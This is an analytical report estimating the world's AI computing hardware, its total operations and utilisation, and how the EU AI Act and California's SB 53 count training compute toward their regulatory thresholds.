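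| End of year | Power (GW) | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Electrical power roughly tripled each year while computing power roughly quadrupled, because newer chips perform more computation per watt. Rounding alone makes the first row uncertain by up to 25%, since a reported 0.2 GW could be between 0.15 and 0.25 GW.

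The most likely source of a large error is the assumption about what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the figures cover only computing equipment, which is the more common usage in the industry. If they cover whole sites, including cooling and electrical losses, the computing equipment's power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and the estimate for 2025 could drop to just over a million H100e. Any power figure for AI depends on what it includes. An A100 chip is rated at 400 watts, but the total is about 930 watts with its share of the server and other computing equipment.

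Colossus has 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1,500 watts per chip, which is consistent with the figure for an H100. But too few companies disclose power data to estimate a world total from it. Counting known clusters would also miss most of the total, since Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that these contained only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

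### Where the methods can be compared

Another way to estimate how much hardware OpenAI rents is to divide its yearly rental spending by the price of an H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI used these figures to work out the spending rate at the end of each year.

This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, 6% below the estimate from power, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, about 30% above the power estimate for that date. The two calculations share few assumptions, so their agreement for 2025 is evidence for both. But the interval for the 2025 spending estimate runs from 1.14 to 2.41 million, so a match within 6% must be partly due to chance.

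The two kinds of evidence conflict for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% as much as OpenAI. Anthropic's cheaper chips could explain some of the gap, and so could a fleet that grew mainly at the end of the year. OpenAI may also have overestimated Anthropic's capacity.

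Growth rates are easier to reconcile. The largest data-centre companies raised their capital spending by about 70% in 2025. If a dollar bought 30–50% more computing power than the year before, the computing power of new hardware should have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5, compared with a factor of 2.7 based on chip sales.

### From chips sold to chips running

The largest correction to the sales figures is for the lag between a chip's sale and its deployment. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two. The difference of about 4 million is more than twice OpenAI's fleet.

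There is little direct evidence on the lag between a chip's sale and its installation. Chipmakers record revenue on delivery, and the customer may be a server manufacturer that has yet to assemble the machine. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported about three months between delivery and the first income from its hardware, and said in late 2025 that it had cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many Blackwell systems for months after delivery. If such delays persisted, sales would eventually fall, because customers would stop buying chips they could not install.

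Using a single typical lag can also be misleading. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of an industry in which two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. Applying a one-year lag to all the chips in the sales figures would count only the 6.9 million H100e sold by the end of 2024 as running. In Epoch AI's example, a third of the chips sold in 2025 would also be running, which brings the total to about 11 million.

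While sales grow this fast, the estimate needs almost no correction for retired chips. The number format barely affects a total measured in H100e, but it does affect a total measured in operations per second. Colossus can perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit and 4 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit, so comparing an old 16-bit figure with a new 8-bit one overstates growth by a factor of two.

Peak speed is also a poor guide to performance on some kinds of work. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Inference often depends more on memory. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may serve models better than an H100. Across the whole industry, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

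### Smuggled chips and China

Smuggling barely affects estimates of the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes the sale of chips that are later smuggled, but it does affect who has the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of world computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. This excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

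ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, tried to include both and estimated 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of computing power | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

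The two totals differ partly because they cover different sources. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 1.2 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's number. Smaller Chinese chipmakers, which Epoch AI doesn't track, add 200,000. The rest of ChinaTalk's total is smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Rented chips are in other countries and usually belong to someone else, so they count towards what Chinese developers can use but not towards what China owns.

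ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is sensitive to individual cases. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $18,000 to $35,000 per H100e, $3 billion would buy about 90,000 to 170,000 H100e. That is below ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips, but it covers only one route into China. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what China's AI models need for training and use, also came to about 2.8 million H100e, but both estimates have wide margins of error.

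### The world total in late 2026

The figure of 20 million H100e is for the end of 2025. Newer growth rates in Epoch AI's data as of 24 November 2026 allow a rough update. About 16 million H100e had been sold by the end of September 2025. If the 2.6-fold growth in capacity applies to this total, the total reached about 42 million by the end of September 2026.

Adding up sales gives a similar estimate. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100e, 65.5% of a total of about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold per year after that, they reached about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026, and the first three quarters of 2026 added 22 million to the 20 million already sold, for a total of 42 million. Broadcom's 2 million H100e of TPUs would be 22% of sales in that third quarter, the same as Google's share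 at the end of 2025.

About 33 million of the 42 million H100e were running at the end of September 2026 if the lag was one quarter, or about 26 million if it was two.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter.

### The five largest developers

The companies that own most of the hardware rent much of it out or use it for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Epoch AI therefore estimates separately how much hardware the leading AI developers have available.

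| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo on its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
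| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | chips at known sites |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's working hardware if the lag is one quarter, and about half if it is two quarters.

The interval for SpaceXAI is the narrowest because most of its chips are at the two Colossus sites, where the company has disclosed the chip counts. DeepMind's is wide because Google doesn't publish how much of its hardware the lab gets. Google had about 3.4 million working H100e and said that half of its AI computing power went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half, mainly to run Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46% overall, or 1.6 million H100e, but a third or two thirds would also be plausible. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind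 had more computing power at the end of 2025.

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic aren't fully comparable. Cloud companies also run both developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the hardware used for this, so its figure includes that hardware, which may be about 10% of the total. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the hardware Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models, which could increase the figure by as much as 25%.

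The ranking may also have changed since. In May 2026, SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its growth at 4-fold per year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. That quarterly spending is equivalent to about $40 billion a year, which would rent 1.8 to 3 million H100e at $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour. The actual number could be lower, since Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price for Colossus.

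## Estimating how many operations that hardware has performed

Public data are enough for a rough estimate of all the AI computation performed up to the end of 2025. The estimate multiplies the total time the installed chips were at work by their peak speed and by the share of that peak they reached. The evidence for the total working time is fairly good, and most of the uncertainty comes from the share of peak speed reached.

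### How much hardware was at work, and for how long

Epoch AI lists chip sales by model and quarter. Adding up the rows gives these totals, in thousands of H100e.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 | 71 | 74 | 91 | 283 |
| 2023 | 117 | 245 | 394 | 534 | 1,289 |
| 2024 | 925 | 1,119 | 1,361 | 1,903 | 5,309 |
| 2025 | 2,718 | 3,047 | 3,892 | not needed | 9,656 (three quarters) |

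If the chips sold in each quarter start running at the beginning of the next, the hardware running in the first quarter of 2023 was the 283,000 H100e sold in 2022, which provided about 71,000 H100e-years over that quarter of a year. Chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 would not start until 2026. The following table gives the hardware running in each quarter, in millions of H100e. The last column gives the H100e-years for each year, which are the sum of the four quarters divided by four.

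| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | H100e-years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 2023 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.59 |
| 2024 | 1.57 | 2.50 | 3.62 | 4.98 | 3.16 |
| 2025 | 6.88 | 9.60 | 12.64 | 16.54 | 11.41 |

The total is 15.3 million H100e-years, and 75% of it falls in 2025. The last quarter of 2025 provided 4.1 million, more than 2022 to 2024 combined. The total would be 11.1 million with a lag of two quarters and about 18 million with no lag.

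### From H100e-years to operations

The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half that, about 990 trillion, with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's specification for a newer chip is consistent with the 16-bit figure. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that a rack of 72 GB200 chips has a 16-bit peak of 360 × 10¹⁵ operations per second if the chips can skip zeros, and 180 × 10¹⁵ if they can't. The lower figure is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. A Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100e, so this works out to 0.99 × 10¹⁵ per H100e.

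The 16-bit peak is more convenient here because most published utilisation figures refer to it. Assuming a utilisation of 30%, the total is

15.3 million × 31.6 million seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁹ operations.

The hardware performed about 1.1 × 10²⁹ of these operations in 2025. Using the 8-bit peak instead requires halving the utilisation to 15%, or the total will be double what it should be.

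If AI chip sales grew 2.7-fold in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, the chips in use in the first three quarters provided about 21 million H100e-years, more than in the previous four years. At the same utilisation, that brought the total to about 3.4 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of September 2026.

The largest published estimate for one training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the total by the end of 2025 equals nearly 300 such runs. At 30% utilisation, one of them takes about 53,000 H100e-years. All the hardware in use at the end of 2025 could have finished it in 28 hours, but OpenAI's share alone would have needed about 11 days.

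### Utilisation in training

Utilisation is the share of time a chip is working multiplied by the share of its peak speed it reaches while working. A chip that works 80% of the time at 35% of its peak speed has a utilisation of 28%.

Engineers usually work out the second share from the size of the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Engineers multiply the operations per token by the number of tokens each chip processes per second, then divide by the chip's peak speed. The result is called model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. MFU includes only the operations the model requires. Chips often repeat some calculations because storing the results would take too much memory, so they perform somewhat more operations than the MFU implies.

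*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both shares for a recent run. Reflection, an AI developer, ran the first stage of training its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips over 21.9 days. Work that counted towards the final model took up 77% of that time. While the run was under way, the chips averaged 18% of their 16-bit peak, and 21% once they were at full pace. Multiplying 77% by 18% gives an overall utilisation of about 14%.

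The size of the run allows a check on that figure. Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens and used 23.4 billion of its parameters for each, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At their rated peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 21.9 days, so the run used 13% of their peak capacity.

Reflection's run restarted 103 times after interruptions, typically losing about an hour each time. The chips were usually calculating again within 10 minutes, but they took another 50 to get back to 95% of their normal speed. For the last fifth of the run, Reflection relaunched it with better failure detection and other fixes, and the productive share of time rose to 92%. The 77% figure also counts 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes as unproductive. Without those days, it would be about 83%.

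Restarts can be much slower than this. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 chips, reports that loading the data and the model's saved state took 33 minutes on average. Reflection's training software took about 4 minutes to start.

Beam may not be typical, since it was Reflection's first open model. But The Information reported an even lower figure for xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia chips and, according to an internal memo, an MFU of about 11%. A researcher at a rival company called this very low, but said most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get above 40%. If the 11% describes only chips that were running a job, xAI's overall utilisation was lower still, since developers often use many chips for a while and then leave some idle while researchers study the results.

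Engineers get higher figures when they tune the software for a particular model and chip. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports such benchmarks for two large language models.

| Model and chip | Number format | Operations per second per chip (trillions) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 34% |
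| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B, H100 | 16-bit | 320 | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, GB200 | 16-bit | 750 | 30% |

These are upper estimates for everyday training because the tests leave out interruptions and force the work to spread evenly over the chips, which doesn't happen by itself in this type of model. Estimates also have to account for the number format. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the GB200's peak speed, but in the two DeepSeek-V3 results it made training only 22% faster.

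### Utilisation in inference and other uses

Developers rarely publish comparable figures for inference, so we mostly have to estimate its utilisation from how the hardware works. To produce one token, a chip reads each parameter from memory and performs about two operations with it. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes, so the chip performs about one operation per byte it reads. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second and can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If it produces text for one user at a time, it therefore reaches at most about 0.3% of its peak.

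Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users together, because the chip then reads each parameter once for all of them. With 64 users the ceiling rises to 22%, though the actual figure is lower because the chip must also read each conversation's stored text. Reading a user's prompt is more efficient than writing the answer because the chip can process many tokens of the prompt at once.

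Demand from users is steadier than demand from researchers, according to The Information, so chips that run finished models may be idle less often. But when in use, they probably run at a smaller share of their peak speed.

Inference counts heavily in the average. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about equally between inference and R&D, and some of the development work is inference too. Reflection, for example, trained Beam in a later stage on the results of the model's own attempts at tasks. That stage used about 10,500 chips over four weeks, more than twice the chip time of the first stage, and at least 80% of the chips were running the model to produce attempts.

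Much of the world's AI hardware also runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. In a test on six chips, *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% utilisation for training such a model, and described low utilisation as common for models that mostly look up stored data and do little arithmetic. The test and the model were both small, so companies with huge recommender systems probably achieve higher utilisation, but it would be surprising if they reached 30%.

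A world average of 30% looks a little high. If half of the hardware did development work at 25% and the other half did inference at 15%, the average would be 20% and the total about 1 × 10²⁹ operations.

### The range of plausible totals

The number of H100e-years is uncertain because the chip estimates and the deployment lag are both uncertain. Sales in the third quarter of 2025 would be 17% lower if every estimate were at the low end of Epoch AI's intervals, and 20% higher if every estimate were at the high end. (Amazon's chips have no interval, so they stay the same in both cases.) The low case below combines an error of about a fifth with a lag of two quarters, and the high case combines it with no lag. The 10% utilisation figure is slightly below the one xAI reported, and most developers struggle to exceed 40% even in training.

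| Case | H100e-years (millions) | Utilisation (16-bit) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 10% | 2.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Central | 15.3 | 30% | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| High | 22 | 40% | 2.7 × 10²⁹ |

Utilisation affects the estimate most. Changing utilisation alone moves the central total between 4.8 × 10²⁸ and 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations, a factor of four. Changing only the H100e-years moves it between 8 × 10²⁸ and 2.1 × 10²⁹, a factor of about 2.4. The true total is more likely to be below the central case than above it, because nearly all measurements of utilisation in real use are below 30%. Even the low total is more than 50 times the number of operations in the largest training run.

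Better sales data would therefore narrow the range only a little. A few large companies could narrow it much more by publishing the average utilisation of their whole fleets, including inference and idle time.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation starts with chips sold in 2022, but older chips had already performed some computation and many of them kept working. A rough estimate of their contribution is possible if yearly sales had been growing 2.3-fold before then, the rate at which Nvidia's total computing power has grown since 2019. All earlier sales would then add up to

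283,000 / (2.3 − 1) ≈ 220,000 H100e.

These chips would have provided about 0.3 million H100e-years by the end of 2021 and at most 0.9 million in the four years after that. Together, these amounts would add about 7% to the total. Google's chips are missing from the data for most of 2022, so the real addition could be twice as large. Even then, it would be small compared with the uncertainty about utilisation.

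The data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024. Epoch AI considers the gap minor because these companies made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. But in its table they account for 25% of the H100e sold in that quarter, mainly because Epoch AI spreads Amazon's chips evenly over the year, even though Amazon's main model only became available late in the year. Either way, the missing chips from 2022 and 2023 would probably add only a few percent to the total, because most of the computation happened later.

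The estimate also omits gaming chips, which can do the same work as data-centre chips. *LLMQ* (2025) presents software for training language models on gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. There are a great many gaming cards, and a hundred million with a twentieth of an H100's speed, for instance, would have the combined peak speed of 5 million H100s. But their owners mostly use them for graphics or leave them switched off. If these hundred million cards spent 1% of their time on AI, they would provide 50,000 H100e-years per year, less than half a percent of what the data-centre chips provided in 2025.

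Ordinary processors in phones, laptops and servers also run AI models. They are even more numerous but much slower at this kind of arithmetic, and most of their work has nothing to do with AI. Their contribution is probably small too, but nobody can estimate it from sales figures alone because it depends on how people use the processors. Totals calculated from the number of tokens that models process avoid this problem because they are based on use.

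### Is peak speed the right unit?

Critics of H100e and similar units object that they measure peak speed, which chips rarely get near because memory and networking usually hold them back. If so, two fleets with the same number of H100e can do very different amounts of useful work. Better memory or faster connections can also increase a fleet's useful work without adding any H100e.

Peak speed doesn't account for the time chips lose waiting for data or instructions, and the Megatron Core benchmarks contain examples of both. DeepSeek-V3 is too large for one chip, so the software divides parts of it among 64 chips, which constantly exchange data. H100s come in servers of eight, with fast connections inside each server and slower ones between servers. With standard software, the exchange between servers would take up nearly half of the training time. A GB200 rack largely solves this problem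 because it has fast connections between all 72 chips. The main limit is then the CPU, which can't send the chips instructions fast enough.

The objection will matter more if chip designs diverge. Some newer inference chips keep the model in memory on the chip itself, so they can read it far faster than an H100. Their peak speed relative to an H100 is therefore a poor guide to how many users they can serve.

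Epoch AI replies that operations per second is still the most useful measure, because performing operations is the basic purpose of an AI chip. A chip that is waiting for data performs no operations, and the calculation of total computation accounts for this through utilisation. Lower utilisation correctly gives a smaller total. The unit causes an error only if some types of chip reach a much larger share of their peak than others and the calculation uses one average for all of them.

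For training on Nvidia's chips, that error seems modest. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e. In the benchmarks it was 2.8 times as fast as an H100 on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.3 times as fast on Qwen3-235B, so the official ratio is about right. The GB300 has the same rating but was 3.4 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3, though even that gap is small next to the fourfold range for utilisation.

The critics have a stronger case on inference, where a rating of 0.15 H100e probably understates the H20's performance. Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s by September 2025, and counting each as a full H100 would raise the estimate of the world's hardware by 8%. That difference hardly matters for the world total, but it would greatly affect estimates of how many users Chinese companies can serve.

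## Which computations belong in the total

An estimate based on hardware includes every operation that AI chips performed, whether they were training a model, running a failed experiment or answering users' questions. Most other uses of "compute" cover only part of this. A regulator usually wants the operations used to produce one model, and a company's accounts separate research from serving customers. For a single model, the widest of these counts can be about 30 times the narrowest.

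### One model's training

The usual estimate of training compute, C, is

C = 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, the network first computes its output, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first step. Two operations plus four makes six.

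Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its training. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR estimated the same figure.

D counts a token every time the model processes it. In one worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is 10 trillion. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models P should count only the active parameters.

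The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier tokens in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission calls this work negligible if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. This is probably a mistake, because the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite for the formula, uses the model's width instead of its number of parameters. The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Almost every language model would meet the condition as the Commission wrote it. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the formula leaves out about 4% of the operations for texts of 8,000 tokens but about half for texts of 200,000.

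The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the duration, peak speed and utilisation, as OpenAI did for AlexNet. This can be unreliable, as one of the Commission's examples shows. A model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 time, from which the Commission calculated 6.5 × 10²³ operations by assuming 50% utilisation. By the 6 × P × D formula, training would have needed about 110 trillion tokens to use that many operations, three times as many tokens as any other model on the list. The true utilisation was probably far below 50%, or the chips spent much of their time on something other than updating the model's parameters.

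According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI also prefers to count operations from the model and its data where it can, because estimates from hardware depend on a guess about utilisation. The estimates it labels "confident" could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and those it labels "likely" by a factor of ten. If a "likely" estimate is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the true total could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶. The two best-known legal thresholds, 10²⁵ in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California, are both in that range, so outsiders often can't tell which laws apply to a model.

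### What the law counts as training

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must provide the evidence.

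The word "cumulative" in the Act means that the count continues past the first big training run. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, though the details are less obvious.

| Counts towards the 10²⁵ | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) | Evaluations and safety tests |
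| Generating training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating training data that is public |
| Training of other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training of a larger "parent" model that this one learns to imitate |
| Further training by the same developer after release | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| | Training of separate models that score this one's answers |
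| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The rule on discarded data can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, written by another model with 300 billion active parameters. That model wrote 10 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter, so writing all 10 trillion took another 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. If the developer had published the synthetic data, the computation used to generate it would apparently not count, and the total would be well under the threshold.

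The parent model's training doesn't count in either case. This is reasonable for a law about individual models, since otherwise the total for every small model that learned from a large one would include the large one's total. But it also means that adding up the figures developers report to the Commission wouldn't give the world's training compute, because some operations would be missing and others would be counted twice where two models contain the same merged parameters.

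Developers must make their estimate before the main run starts, and it must be accurate to within 30%. They must also count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the obligations of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold.

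The threshold is now low for a leading developer. At 30% utilisation, the hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five hours. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold that year. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

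The figure was still 10²⁵ in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces. Under the Act, the Commission must amend the figure when technical progress makes this necessary. The amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend the obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

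The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that gave low priority to the rule that would set the criteria for doing so. For now, the count of operations matters more than legislators may have intended.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on the results of the model's own attempts at tasks) or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the EU's law, SB 53 does not mention synthetic data in its definition. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but well under the Californian one. The largest run with a published estimate, about 5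 × 10²⁶ operations, exceeds both.

### Experiments and failed runs

The legal counts leave out most of the computation a developer does before the final training run. OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of released models.

The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. They gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was amortised, meaning OpenAI spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. Assuming three years would raise that to $3 billion and lower the final runs' share from about 10% to 8%. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last months of the year were projections.

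To estimate the cost of the final runs, Epoch AI counted models released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, since developers usually pay for a run some months before the release. GPT-4.5 dominates the result. Epoch AI estimates that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of roughly $400 million, but the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. GPT-4o, for example, probably took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

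Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, the final runs would account for only about a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere is much more certain than the 10% figure.

OpenAI's pattern could have been unusual, since a company at the frontier has to find out for itself what works. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they went public.

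| Developer | R&D computing spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits the idea that followers can skip experiments others have already done, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove the research spending on those models. Three companies are too few to explain the differences, but final runs were a minority of the spending at all three.

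These are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If utilisation were 30% in final runs and 20% in everything else, final runs would account for 14% of OpenAI's R&D operations. If utilisation in everything else were only 10%, the share would be 24%.

Besides experiments and failed runs, the other 90% includes compute used to generate synthetic data, some of which the Commission would count as training compute, and compute used to train models that OpenAI never released. Whether a large run appears as a final run or as research therefore depends partly on whether the company liked the result.

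The computation used in final training runs can fall while the total used in development rises. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5's whole development probably used more, because OpenAI's yearly R&D spending on computing was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Counting only final runs would suggest that OpenAI had cut back. A count of the computation a developer needs to make progress should include experiments, though how much they contributed to better algorithms is a separate question.

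### Serving users

OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, or 26% of its computing budget. In 2025 it split its computing roughly evenly between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI. Its spending was consistent with that split. If $9 billion of the $16.3 billion it spent on cloud computing that year went to R&D, as projected, about $7.3 billion was left for inference, four times as much as in 2024.

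As with the estimate of OpenAI's hardware, Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion leaves out Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models.

Hardware split evenly between R&D and inference can also perform unequal numbers of operations, because utilisation can differ between the two uses. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100e on average in 2025. If half of them did R&D at 25% utilisation and the other half did inference at 15%, they would have performed about 3.5 × 10²⁷ and 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations respectively, and inference would be 38% of the total.

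Inference can also be estimated from the number of tokens. A model that is only being used doesn't need the backward step of training, so the formula is

inference operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens.

In October 2025 Google said that it processed over 1.3 quadrillion (1.3 × 10¹⁵) tokens per month across its products. That month OpenAI reported 6 billion tokens per minute, or about 260 trillion per month, excluding ChatGPT. Its figure covers only its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. The table shows how much computation these volumes amount to over a year under three assumptions about the average model.

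| Average active parameters | Google, operations per year | OpenAI's API, operations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 300 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |

The assumption about parameters changes the result by a factor of 30, and neither company publishes its main models' parameter counts. Open models give some idea of the range. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion. The largest commercial models may use many more. But Google's total also includes tokens from small, fast models, so its average could be well below 100 billion.

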